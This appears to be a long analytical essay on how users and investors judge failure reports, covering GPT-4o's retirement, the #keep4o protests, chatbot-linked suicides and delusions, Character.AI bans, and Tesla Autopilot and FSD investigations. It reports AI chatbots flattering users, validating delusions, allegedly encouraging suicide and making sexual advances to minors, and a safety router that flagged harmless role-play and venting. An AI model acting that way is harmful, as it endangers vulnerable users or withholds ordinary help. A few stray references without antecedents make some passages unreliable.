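According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering and agreeable, then withdrew the update but kept the model.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. At the launch event, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

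Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) lists further lawsuits over the deaths of four people aged 17 to 48. All five died between April and August 2025, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for most of that time. The families claim that ChatGPT persuaded their relatives to kill themselves, isolated them from the people around them and kept them from getting professional help.

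OpenAI had also begun to treat attachment as a safety problem. On 26 August it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o. On 2 September it announced a router that would pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-conversation. Users who complained that they had selected GPT-4o but were getting answers from another model could therefore be right.

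The router was a main target of criticism when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder reports that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most sharply critical. Users said the router reacted to venting about work, harmless romantic language and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some wanted paying customers to be able to turn it off. A user can believe the reports of suicides, accept that GPT-4o failed people in a crisis, and still think that a system which treats a game as an emergency works badly.

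OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Users posted more about it around that date than at any other time in the eight months Wu studied.

### Contempt from inside OpenAI

On 6 November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." An aligned model reliably behaves as people intend, so calling 4o insufficiently aligned was a safety claim, and he might have had good evidence for it. Hoping it would die was an insult to people who thought of the model as a friend. He later deleted the post.

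According to Wu, such remarks became linked to users' questions about OpenAI's attitude and responsibilities. They probably reduced trust, but nobody has measured by how much. Trust in OpenAI and its handling of the dispute was the most common theme in Wu's data, but the router and the two removals could explain that without roon's post. Users had some reason to take the post as a sign that the company didn't care about them, but less reason to reject its safety claim, since an employee might despise a model because he had seen it do harm.

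OpenAI's criticism of GPT-4o is harder to weigh than most corporate admissions. It served the company's interests by making GPT-5 look better and helping to justify a change that users opposed, but it could also help the families who were suing the company.

### What the protesters wrote

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal in August. He found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, and suggested that Japanese users were more inclined to see the change as the loss of a relationship. The sample is small, and over 90% of it came from X, so the gap may partly reflect who uses X in each language. Naito coded the posts with GPT-5 as a second coder and settled disagreements himself.

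Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August, written by only 381 accounts. Two researchers coded all the posts and agreed closely. Relational attachment appeared in 27% of posts and practical dependence in 13%, while 59% of posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

Lai also looked at when complaints became demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They weren't significantly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used the language of rights. Some of this link may come from the wording itself, because a person who writes that OpenAI forced a model on him is already close to talking about rights. Lai sympathizes with the users and presents the episode as a small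 example of "data colonialism".

Lai's explanation of why people protested instead of leaving is more persuasive. One user who named his companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." If Rui can exist only on GPT-4o, moving to Google's Gemini won't bring him back, so the only remedy is to get OpenAI to reverse its decision.

Wu's much larger sample fits this explanation. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026 in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify:

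| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and trust in the company | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organising the protest | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o's distinctive value | 9.5% |
| Routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to the model's behaviour | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI managed the removal and replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
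| No clear theme | 22.8% |

About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 36.7% cited trust or the relationship, 30.6% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Many protesters therefore valued GPT-4o for its usefulness as well as its companionship.

People who welcomed GPT-5 had little reason to write #keep4o, so a sample drawn from the hashtag can't show what most users thought. The accounts in Wu's sample wrote about ten posts each on average, and a few very active people could have influenced the percentages. So far, Wu had checked the coding only for the reasons given in 200 posts, with one human coder, and had not yet checked the themes. Wu, too, is sympathetic to the users and argues for giving them a formal role in decisions about changing or retiring models.

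The three studies don't show whether protesters discounted the reports of suicides. Naito and Lai stopped collecting posts before the Raine family sued, and Wu had no category for reactions to such reports. Wu counted 3,563 posts that objected to stigma, including descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional, but users can reject that description of themselves and still believe the model harmed someone else.

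### Testing the claim of lost empathy

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with three OpenAI models, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

| Model | Empathy | Crisis detection | Advice safety |
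|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 8.41 | 9.70 |
| o4-mini | 8.80 | 8.93 | 9.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.83 | 9.20 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences were clearer. GPT-4o was the worst at recognising that someone was in danger, but the best at leaving medical questions to professionals and avoiding harmful advice. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

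These results support OpenAI's concern about GPT-4o more than they refute the users. All three models scored almost 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. The scripts had ten turns each, whereas many protesters had talked to GPT-4o for months. A reply can also score highly for acknowledging someone's feelings and still sound cold to a person used to a different voice.

The study has other limits. No human clinicians checked the scores, and the AI judge is a product of the company that Michael Keeman founded. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so the results may not apply to the full model that paying users disliked.

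Long-standing users had evidence that average test scores don't capture. Someone who has worked with one model for a year knows how it handles their projects and may notice when it changes. One creative professional called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business". Neurodivergent users who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or manage daily tasks told OpenAI that stricter filters and lost context had made it harder to use.

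Outsiders can no longer check many of these comparisons. By August 2026, OpenAI still hadn't given programmers a fixed copy of GPT-4o's later version, and the newest fixed copy they could use dated from November 2024.

Long use of a chatbot is much weaker evidence about rare harms, as with the erased drives. When the model fails someone at a dangerous moment, that person may also be too distressed to recognise the failure, let alone report it.

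### A forum for people with AI partners

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. The researchers used Claude to help sort the posts. Far more posts mentioned relationships with ChatGPT (36.7%) than with Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%), although OpenAI didn't design ChatGPT as a companion.

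The researchers classified 15.43% of the posts about community support as advocacy and resistance to outside criticism. Posts about community support made up only 11.62% of the sample, so this category accounted for about 1.8% of all posts, or roughly 27. A separate classification found advocacy for wider acceptance of AI relationships in 11.4% of posts, but people can ask for acceptance without answering a critic. By either measure, most posts were about other things, such as sharing pictures of members with their companions or coping with updates.

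Some of the criticism they resisted was abuse. One member received a message asking whether she was "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot. Another told the forum's harassers that they were driving out isolated people and making them more isolated. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who regards AI companionship as a threat to public health, shares part of this concern. In a video that *Can't help falling in love… with a bot* analysed, he warned that stigma can make people rely more on the AI for comfort. Stigma may also discourage them from telling anyone when the AI harms them.

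Members did describe harm. They acknowledged emotional dependence in 9.5% of posts, described losing touch with reality in 4.6%, and mentioned suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. Another 1.9% of posts warned others about risks. But members reported a clear net benefit in 25.4% of posts, compared with net harm in 3.0%. One member who reported a benefit, a woman with borderline personality disorder, wrote that talking to her companion left her with more energy for her human friends.

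These figures can't show how often AI companions help or hurt people. Someone who has been badly hurt may leave the forum, and members' votes helped decide which posts the researchers saw. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second AI model, the two models' classifications agreed only moderately. The researchers state that they want to destigmatise AI companionship, and this aim may have affected how they interpreted the posts.

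### How Character.AI users received reports of suicides

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbot characters, many of which its users create. In October 2024 the New York Times reported that the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, was suing the company. He had spent months talking to its chatbots, including one named after Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones. Know Your Meme's *Character.AI Teen Suicide Lawsuit* records that users had noticed the day before the report that the Targaryen bots were gone. The removal looked like a safety measure, but users did not yet know of any reason for it.

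Some users reportedly blamed families. Robo Rhythms' *Parents Sue Character AI Over Child Safety Concerns* describes users complaining about "irresponsible parenting" and arguing that minors gained access only by lying about their age. It is an undated blog post, so it is weak evidence of how common those views were.

Users' reactions were better documented a year later, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators and was facing several lawsuits over young users. In *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, Harrison Dupré quotes a wide range of reactions from the r/CharacterAI forum. Some self-described minors blamed parents who had raised safety concerns, others blamed the developers, and one wrote, "I very much blame my own fellow teenagers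 over anything."

Many adults supported a ban on minors in principle, partly because they thought children made the site worse, but some refused to upload identity documents to prove their age. Several minors also welcomed the ban. One called the app "a drug" and said losing it was for the better. Another had spent 13 hours a day on it and thought it had stunted his social skills, but also felt it kept him alive.

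None of the users Harrison Dupré quotes denied that the deaths had happened or that chatbots could do harm. A journalist chose these comments, so they can't show that denial was rare, but in them attached users do describe serious harm to themselves. Those who blamed parents or other teenagers may have been excusing the product. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ordinary participants saw the developer as a strong cause and therefore attributed less to the user. But they weren't judging these cases, and a person can reasonably hold both a company and a parent responsible.

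Users could also oppose the ban without doubting the reports behind it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found that some users wanted stronger protection for minors but objected to abrupt bans that also removed emotional and creative support. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that the ban itself could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI gradually reduced teenagers' chat time and gave them lists of mental health resources.

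Users who were attached to the chatbot still criticized the company. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* describes a revolt by Character.AI users over advertisements, usage limits, fewer models and frustrating guardrails. Because these users complained about guardrails and advertisements together, we can infer little from their anger about whether they think the app is dangerous.

Companion users also report safety failures unprompted. Young people in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) complained that adult characters on Character.AI made sexual or romantic advances to their underage personas, and that filters blocked fairly ordinary cartoon violence. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found similar complaints about unwanted advances in reviews of Replika, 21 of them from people who said they were minors. Users have good reason to report behaviour that spoils the relationship,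 but they are less likely to report a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, even when that agreement harms them.

### Reports of delusions

This problem is most serious when a chatbot encourages a delusion. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and found clear delusions in 102 of them. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. In 40.5% of all the reports, the person didn't recognise that they were unwell (loss of insight). Someone in that state won't report a failure if they think the chatbot is helping them, as with the users whom r/accelerate banned. A friend or relative has to report it, often without having seen the conversations.

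The most common theme of the delusions, found in 47 cases, was that the AI was conscious. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI forbid discussion of AI consciousness because they think it derails the forum. The rule may help members stay grounded, but it also makes it harder for researchers reading the forum to tell how many members believe AI is conscious.

Users can object to the phrase "AI psychosis" without discounting these reports. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the term lumps together different conditions and risks treating some fairly ordinary beliefs and behaviour as illness. A person who wonders whether his chatbot is conscious, for example, may not be ill.

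Readers also have good reason to be cautious about the number of cases, since several articles may describe the same person. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that 71 news articles described only 36 separate cases, and that most such reports came from journalists rather than from verified clinical data.

OpenAI's own estimates make it hard to dismiss the subject as a media invention. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports the company's figures for 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. In a given week, about 0.07% of them, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder described more than a million people a week as "negatively affected by ChatGPT", but the estimates don't show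 that ChatGPT harmed them. Many of these people may have been ill or suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have found it helpful.

The lawsuits could provide better evidence about cause, but some will probably end without a ruling on it. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle cases brought by several families over teenagers' suicides.

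## Tesla owners and shareholders

Many people who drive a Tesla also own shares in the company, so a report that its software failed can cost them money as well as challenge their opinion of a car they love. Tesla intended Autopilot, the older of its two main systems, for highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also drives on city streets, but despite its name, the driver must still watch the road. Tesla's share price depends heavily on the hope that FSD will soon need no driver.

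A financial stake should make investors judge failure reports more accurately in private but speak about them less candidly in public. If a report lowers the price of Tesla shares by 5%, someone who holds $50,000 worth loses $2,500 whether or not he believes it. If the report is true, he would do best to accept it early and sell before others do. But for as long as he owns the shares, he gains if other people doubt it. Research on how investors handle news suggests that their private judgments are less accurate than this reasoning predicts.

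### Avoiding bad news and choosing company

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The Ostrich Effect*, found that Scandinavian and American investors looked up the value of their own holdings more often when the market was rising than when it was flat or falling. The researchers argue that a confirmed loss hurts more than a suspected one, so people who have heard a little bad news put off learning the rest. In *Financial Attention* (2016), Sicherman and colleagues found from daily records that investors' online account logins fell by 9.5% after market declines.

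Not every group of investors behaves this way. *The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi et al., 2014) found that British investors checked their portfolios more often after daily losses as well as gains. An investor who trades actively has more reason to check after a bad day than someone saving for retirement.

If the ostrich effect extends from prices to product news, a Tesla shareholder who sees a headline about a crash may not open the article. He would then be avoiding the evidence rather than discounting it. The experiments on loyal customers could not detect this avoidance because the researchers showed every participant the bad news.

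Investors who read about their shares tend to favour what they already believe. *Confirmation Bias, Overconfidence, and Investment Performance* (Park and colleagues, 2010) reports a field experiment with 502 investors on one of South Korea's largest stock message boards. The investors treated messages that supported their view of a stock differently from messages that contradicted it. Those with the stronger bias were also more overconfident, and the overconfident investors expected higher returns, traded more often and earned less. The study can't establish that the bias caused the lower returns, but it gives little support to the idea that having money at risk stops people from favouring what they already believe.

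In *Echo Chambers*, Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023) followed a much larger group: 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network where investors can label themselves bullish (expecting a stock's price to rise) or bearish (expecting it to fall). Bulls were five times more likely than bears to follow a user who was bullish about the same stock. As a result, over a 50-day period, bulls saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than bears did. The pattern held even among professionals and was strongest among investors who traded on their beliefs. Beliefs formed in these echo chambers were also associated with lower returns.

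A Tesla bull with a feed like this would tend to hear about an FSD failure late, and often from someone attacking the product. He might weigh each message properly and still end up too confident, because he had chosen whose messages to see. Both studies concerned opinions about stocks, though, and nobody has repeated them with reports of product failures.

### The short seller's stake

A short seller bets that a share price will fall. He borrows shares, sells them, and later has to buy the same number to return to the lender. If he sells 100 borrowed shares at $400 and buys them back at $300, he makes $10,000, less fees. If the price rises to $600, he loses $20,000, and there is no limit to how much he can lose.

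A short seller, unlike a shareholder, gains when people believe a failure report, whether or not it is true, provided they believe it until he has bought the shares back. But searching for real faults is also a good way to find companies whose shares will fall. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misrepresented their finances and found that short selling rose over the 19 months before the public learned of the misrepresentation, so short sellers as a group had noticed something true. A reader who learns that a critic is short therefore has reason to check which evidence he selected and how he interpreted it, but not to assume that the evidence is invented.

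### The petition about sudden acceleration

In December 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor shorting Tesla's stock, asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recall every Model S, Model X and Model 3, alleging that they could accelerate by themselves. Tesla replied in January 2020 that the petition was "completely false" and that a short seller had brought it.

Sparks relied on complaints that drivers had sent to NHTSA. By the end of 2020 he had identified 232, of which 203 reported crashes, and he argued that so many complaints indicated "a severe and systemic malfunction". According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), investigators reviewed 217 crashes and obtained recorded data or video for 118. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with such data, the accelerator had reached at least 85% of its travel. Drivers did not brake in 90% of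 these crashes, and in the rest they began braking less than a second before impact. The investigators concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

In one complaint, driver error seemed impossible because the car had moved while parked and empty. NHTSA found that the car's motors had been off and that it had most likely slid down a snowy driveway.

The drivers who complained had mostly never met, and many were probably sincere. A driver who presses the wrong pedal believes he is braking, so he will report that the car surged on its own, much as he would if the electronics had failed. Two hundred independent complaints of this kind are poor evidence of an electronic fault, because a common human error would also produce them.

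The recorded data had weaknesses too. Ronald Belt, a researcher whose analysis Sparks had added to his petition, argued that voltage spikes could create a false accelerator signal. A car with that fault might record a pedal press that never happened, so his claim couldn't be ruled out from the logs alone. Tesla, which had a stake in the answer, had also supplied much of the data. But NHTSA noted that the pedal has two independent sensors, and anyone proposing an electronic cause would also have to explain why 86% of the crashes happened in parking lots, driveways and similar places where drivers expect to brake. About half happened in the driver's first six months with the car, when drivers are less familiar with it and more likely to make a mistake.

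A second petition asked NHTSA to reopen the case on Belt's theory, and the resulting review of an estimated 2.2 million cars ran from June 2023 to 4 December 2026. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no basis for linking the theory to the incidents and considered driver error the likely cause. According to AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026), the agency's summary listed 336 complaints, including 250 crashes or fires, 94 injuries and three deaths.

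Another critic, Costas Lakafossis, accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but blamed the design of Tesla's controls, including one-pedal driving, in which the car slows when the driver releases the accelerator. NHTSA denied his petition as well, in March 2026. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition* (2026) points out that this decision left Belt's theory open, so the two denials rejected separate arguments. Tesla supporters who dismissed Sparks because he was a short seller were right about the cars, but the evidence for this was the crash data, not his short position.

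### The crash in Spring, Texas

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both men inside. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. A local constable told reporters that his investigators were certain nobody had been driving. News organisations around the world repeated this, and many readers concluded that the men had been using Autopilot.

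Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied within two days that the data recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been on. Musk, unlike the constable, had an obvious stake in the matter, but he was right. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, reported three weeks after the crash that a home security camera had filmed the owner getting into the driver's seat. Its final report in 2023 concluded that the owner was driving and lost control at high speed while impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

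The first account had seemed plausible because of where the bodies were, and because a Tesla could be made to drive with no one in the driver's seat. Consumer Reports demonstrated this on a test track a few days later. Its test showed that such an accident was possible, but many people treated it as evidence that the first account was true.

A similar dispute followed another Texas crash in June 2026, when a Model 3 hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) traces that claim to the driver's statement to sheriff's deputies. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB later found he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator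 all the way down. He may therefore have been telling the truth about using the system, although it didn't drive the car into the house.

The same distinction matters for crash statistics. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more deadly accidents in federal records. "Engaged" means that a system was reportedly on at or shortly before the crash. A critic who blames the software for every such death makes the mistake many readers made about Spring, but a supporter who assumes that the driver always pressed the wrong pedal has no better evidence.

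### Phantom braking

Late in 2021, many owners themselves reported a different fault to NHTSA, saying their cars had braked suddenly on open highways while cruise control or Autopilot was on. Tesla had recently stopped using radar in these cars and begun relying on cameras alone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a summary by its Office of Defects Investigation, records that complaints grew from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened an investigation of 695,000 cars.

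The car typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Tesla's records showed some behaviour that was consistent with the change from radar to cameras. The company released software updates intended to fix the problem in February and March 2022.

The agency eventually counted 1,182 public complaints sent to it directly and 25,731 incidents in Tesla's own records, about 22 times as many. Even if every incident had involved a different car, fewer than 4% of the cars under investigation would have been affected. Most owners could therefore truthfully reply that their own cars were fine. Many Claude users gave a similar reply about Claude in 2025.

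Publicity made the complaints harder to interpret. NHTSA noted that they coincided with an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of its own investigation and several media reports. Some owners may have learned from the news that the braking was a known fault and that the government wanted to hear about it. Others may have blamed the fault for ordinary braking. Either way, the rise in complaints doesn't show how quickly the fault was spreading.

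The later decline in reports to NHTSA, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, is equally ambiguous. Tesla's updates probably helped, but owners could also have got used to the braking or lost interest in reporting it. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla, because it had found no collisions and considered the danger low. Critics who called the braking deadly had therefore overstated the danger, but the owners had reported a real problem, and NHTSA stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

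### The Autopilot recall

The largest Autopilot recall resulted more from crashes than from complaints. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles. These crashes were unusually hard to overlook because police officers or firefighters were often already at the scene and had no reason to protect the car's reputation.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The company didn't agree with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but it released software that gave drivers more warnings to pay attention. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part. On the same day the agency began examining whether the recall had worked,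 partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That inquiry was still open in May 2026.

Tesla delivered the fix over the internet, so a supporter could call the recall a mere update. Musk had complained earlier in 2023 that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong", according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). He had a point about convenience, since nobody had to visit a garage, but the way a company delivers a repair doesn't change how dangerous the fault was.

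### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA began investigating whether FSD broke traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that about 2.88 million cars had the software, and cites complaints from the public, crash reports that companies must file, and media reports as sources for the case. Bloomberg's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported 58 incidents. The Miami Herald reported that these included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

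A separate NHTSA list identifies the media reports, all of them tests or reviews, as articles in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes. In the Forbes article, Brooke Crothers described FSD failing in his own new Model Y, so the agency was using a customer's published account alongside formal complaints. Such articles deserve some caution because dramatic failures attract readers, but a named reviewer's account of a particular drive gives investigators something they can check.

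By December 2025, NHTSA had widened the inquiry to at least 80 violations. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* divides them into 62 complaints from owners, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media. If these figures are right, owners reported more than three-quarters of the known cases. The investigation was still active at the end of May 2026.

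NHTSA is separately investigating how FSD performs in fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis. The investigation then covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency learned of these from company crash reports and the media, and listed no complaints from the public.

### Fans with cameras

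Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. It used a small number of Model Y cars with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla invited the first passengers, many of whom were investors or ran popular accounts about the company. They filmed their rides and posted the videos the same day.

The investor and podcaster Rob Maurer filmed his robotaxi entering a left-turn lane, hesitating, and then continuing into an empty lane for oncoming traffic. Bloomberg reported the next day that other videos showed robotaxis exceeding the speed limit. In one, Herbert Ong, who runs a Tesla fan account, admired the car for keeping up with traffic at 39 miles per hour, where the limit was 35. NHTSA said it was aware of the incidents and had contacted Tesla for more information.

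The passengers liked Tesla and had no motive to stage failures, which made their videos better evidence. Their fondness also affected what they noticed. Ong, for example, recorded the speeding without treating it as a fault. A supporter who means to praise the product can still contribute to a failure report, as long as he publishes the whole ride and lets other people judge it.

Tesla had chosen the passengers, and they chose which videos to post. A fan might film ten rides and post only the best one, and a critic might then share only the worst ten seconds of that video. The videos could show that a robotaxi had driven on the wrong side of the road, but not how often this happened.

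Regulators still use such footage. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on speeding in school zones records a petition with links to three videos, which the agency received on 23 September 2026. The agency opened a review covering an estimated 1,000 robotaxis on 9 October and had not decided the case by early December.

### The Reuters investigation

In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's safety claims, reprinted in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The reporters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review how Tesla compared FSD with human drivers. They also interviewed a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, who had marked good and bad driving in video from customers' cars to train the software.

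Tesla's finance chief had claimed in July 2025 that a car using FSD was ten times safer, and said this would drive sales. The company's chair repeated the figure at the November shareholder meeting that approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Ten of the 11 researchers considered the statistics misleading marketing. They objected to several of Tesla's choices:

| What Tesla did | Why it made FSD look safer |
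|---|---|
| Counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes that required a tow truck | Many crashes that need a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag |
| Compared its cars, on average 4.1 years old, with a national fleet averaging 12.8 years | New cars of most makes have features that prevent crashes |
| Counted a crash only if FSD was on at the time or within the five seconds before | A driver may take over too late; federal reporting rules use 30 seconds |
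| Ignored drivers' freedom to switch FSD off | Drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic |

Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, corrected the first problem for Reuters by counting only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. Teslas using driver assistance then travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average car, instead of ten times as far. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Benedetti didn't conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the other problems remained, and Reuters found that those problems cast doubt on whether it was safer at all.

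In November 2025, Tesla stopped counting miles driven on Autopilot in its safety figures. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are less frequent. Tesla then claimed on its website that FSD was seven times safer, but it still made a mismatched comparison between crashes that deployed airbags and crashes that required a tow truck. Even a perfect comparison would measure a person and FSD working together, since the driver is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. It wouldn't show how safe the car would be alone, which the value of Tesla's shares depends on.

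The former labellers described videos in which cars using FSD failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, struck animals without braking and drove into construction zones. One car hit a concrete wall. Two labellers recalled cars nearly hitting children. A group known informally as the "trauma team" reviewed near misses with pedestrians, and managers restricted access to its clips. Five labellers said that FSD regularly broke speed limits, which engineers treated as a low priority.

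Seven of the nine wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. The engineer, who had reviewed crash data for years, said "don't trust Elon on this" and dismissed the company's safety claims.

Reuters didn't see the videos, so these accounts depend on the memories of people who had left the company. The job may also have made the labellers too pessimistic. *Report Questions Tesla's FSD Safety Data Claims*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, relays the argument that anyone who watches a system fail all day will lose confidence in it. The labellers knew a great deal about how FSD fails, but they saw only the clips that managers assigned them, which included far fewer of the uneventful miles. Their distrust is therefore strong evidence that certain failures happened, but a poor guide to how often they did.

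Some of their testimony, however, was about frequency. Two screens in the Utah office displayed how many miles cars travelled between driver interventions, and one former employee said the number went "up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. Electrek has long criticised Tesla's statistics, but its *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* disagrees about the trend. It judged that FSD was clearly getting better on cars with newer hardware and warned that this could make drivers complacent.

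Four of the former staff described preparations that made Tesla's public demonstrations look better than the technology was. For weeks before a presentation at a film studio in October 2024, workers filmed the route every night, and labellers marked its kerbs and lane lines by hand. They did similar work in Austin before the robotaxi launch, although Musk had told investors that Tesla's approach didn't need detailed local maps. A smooth ride there therefore gave an invited fan good evidence of how the cars drove in that part of Austin, but much less evidence of how they would drive in his own town.

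Four of the labellers said managers often started new projects in response to news stories or social media posts. A video of sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch and blinding a camera led to work on glare, and articles about FSD failing to stop at railway crossings led to work on crossings. Supporters who drive such reports off a forum may therefore delay repairs to their own cars.

Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions, which left the objections to its statistics unanswered. The company often ignores the press, so its silence doesn't confirm the labellers' stories. NHTSA referred questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment.

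OECD's *Tesla Faces Scrutiny Over Misleading FSD Safety Data in Europe* (2026) records that Tesla gave its own safety statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands while seeking approval for FSD. In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a 16 June letter asking NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the statistics. According to the letter, Tesla's count may miss some of the worst crashes, because a car can't send its data to the company if its communications equipment is destroyed.

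### Counting robotaxi crashes

Critics could use the figures on Tesla's robotaxis just as carelessly. Gioino reported in February 2026 that the robotaxis had been in 14 crashes in Austin since the launch. The fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about one crash every 57,000 miles. Human drivers average one minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to Tesla's own safety report. On that comparison the robotaxis crashed four times as often, even though most had an employee on board who could intervene.

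The estimate is rough because the mileage is extrapolated from a November figure and 14 crashes is a small sample. If chance were the only source of error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is worse than Tesla's figure for human drivers.

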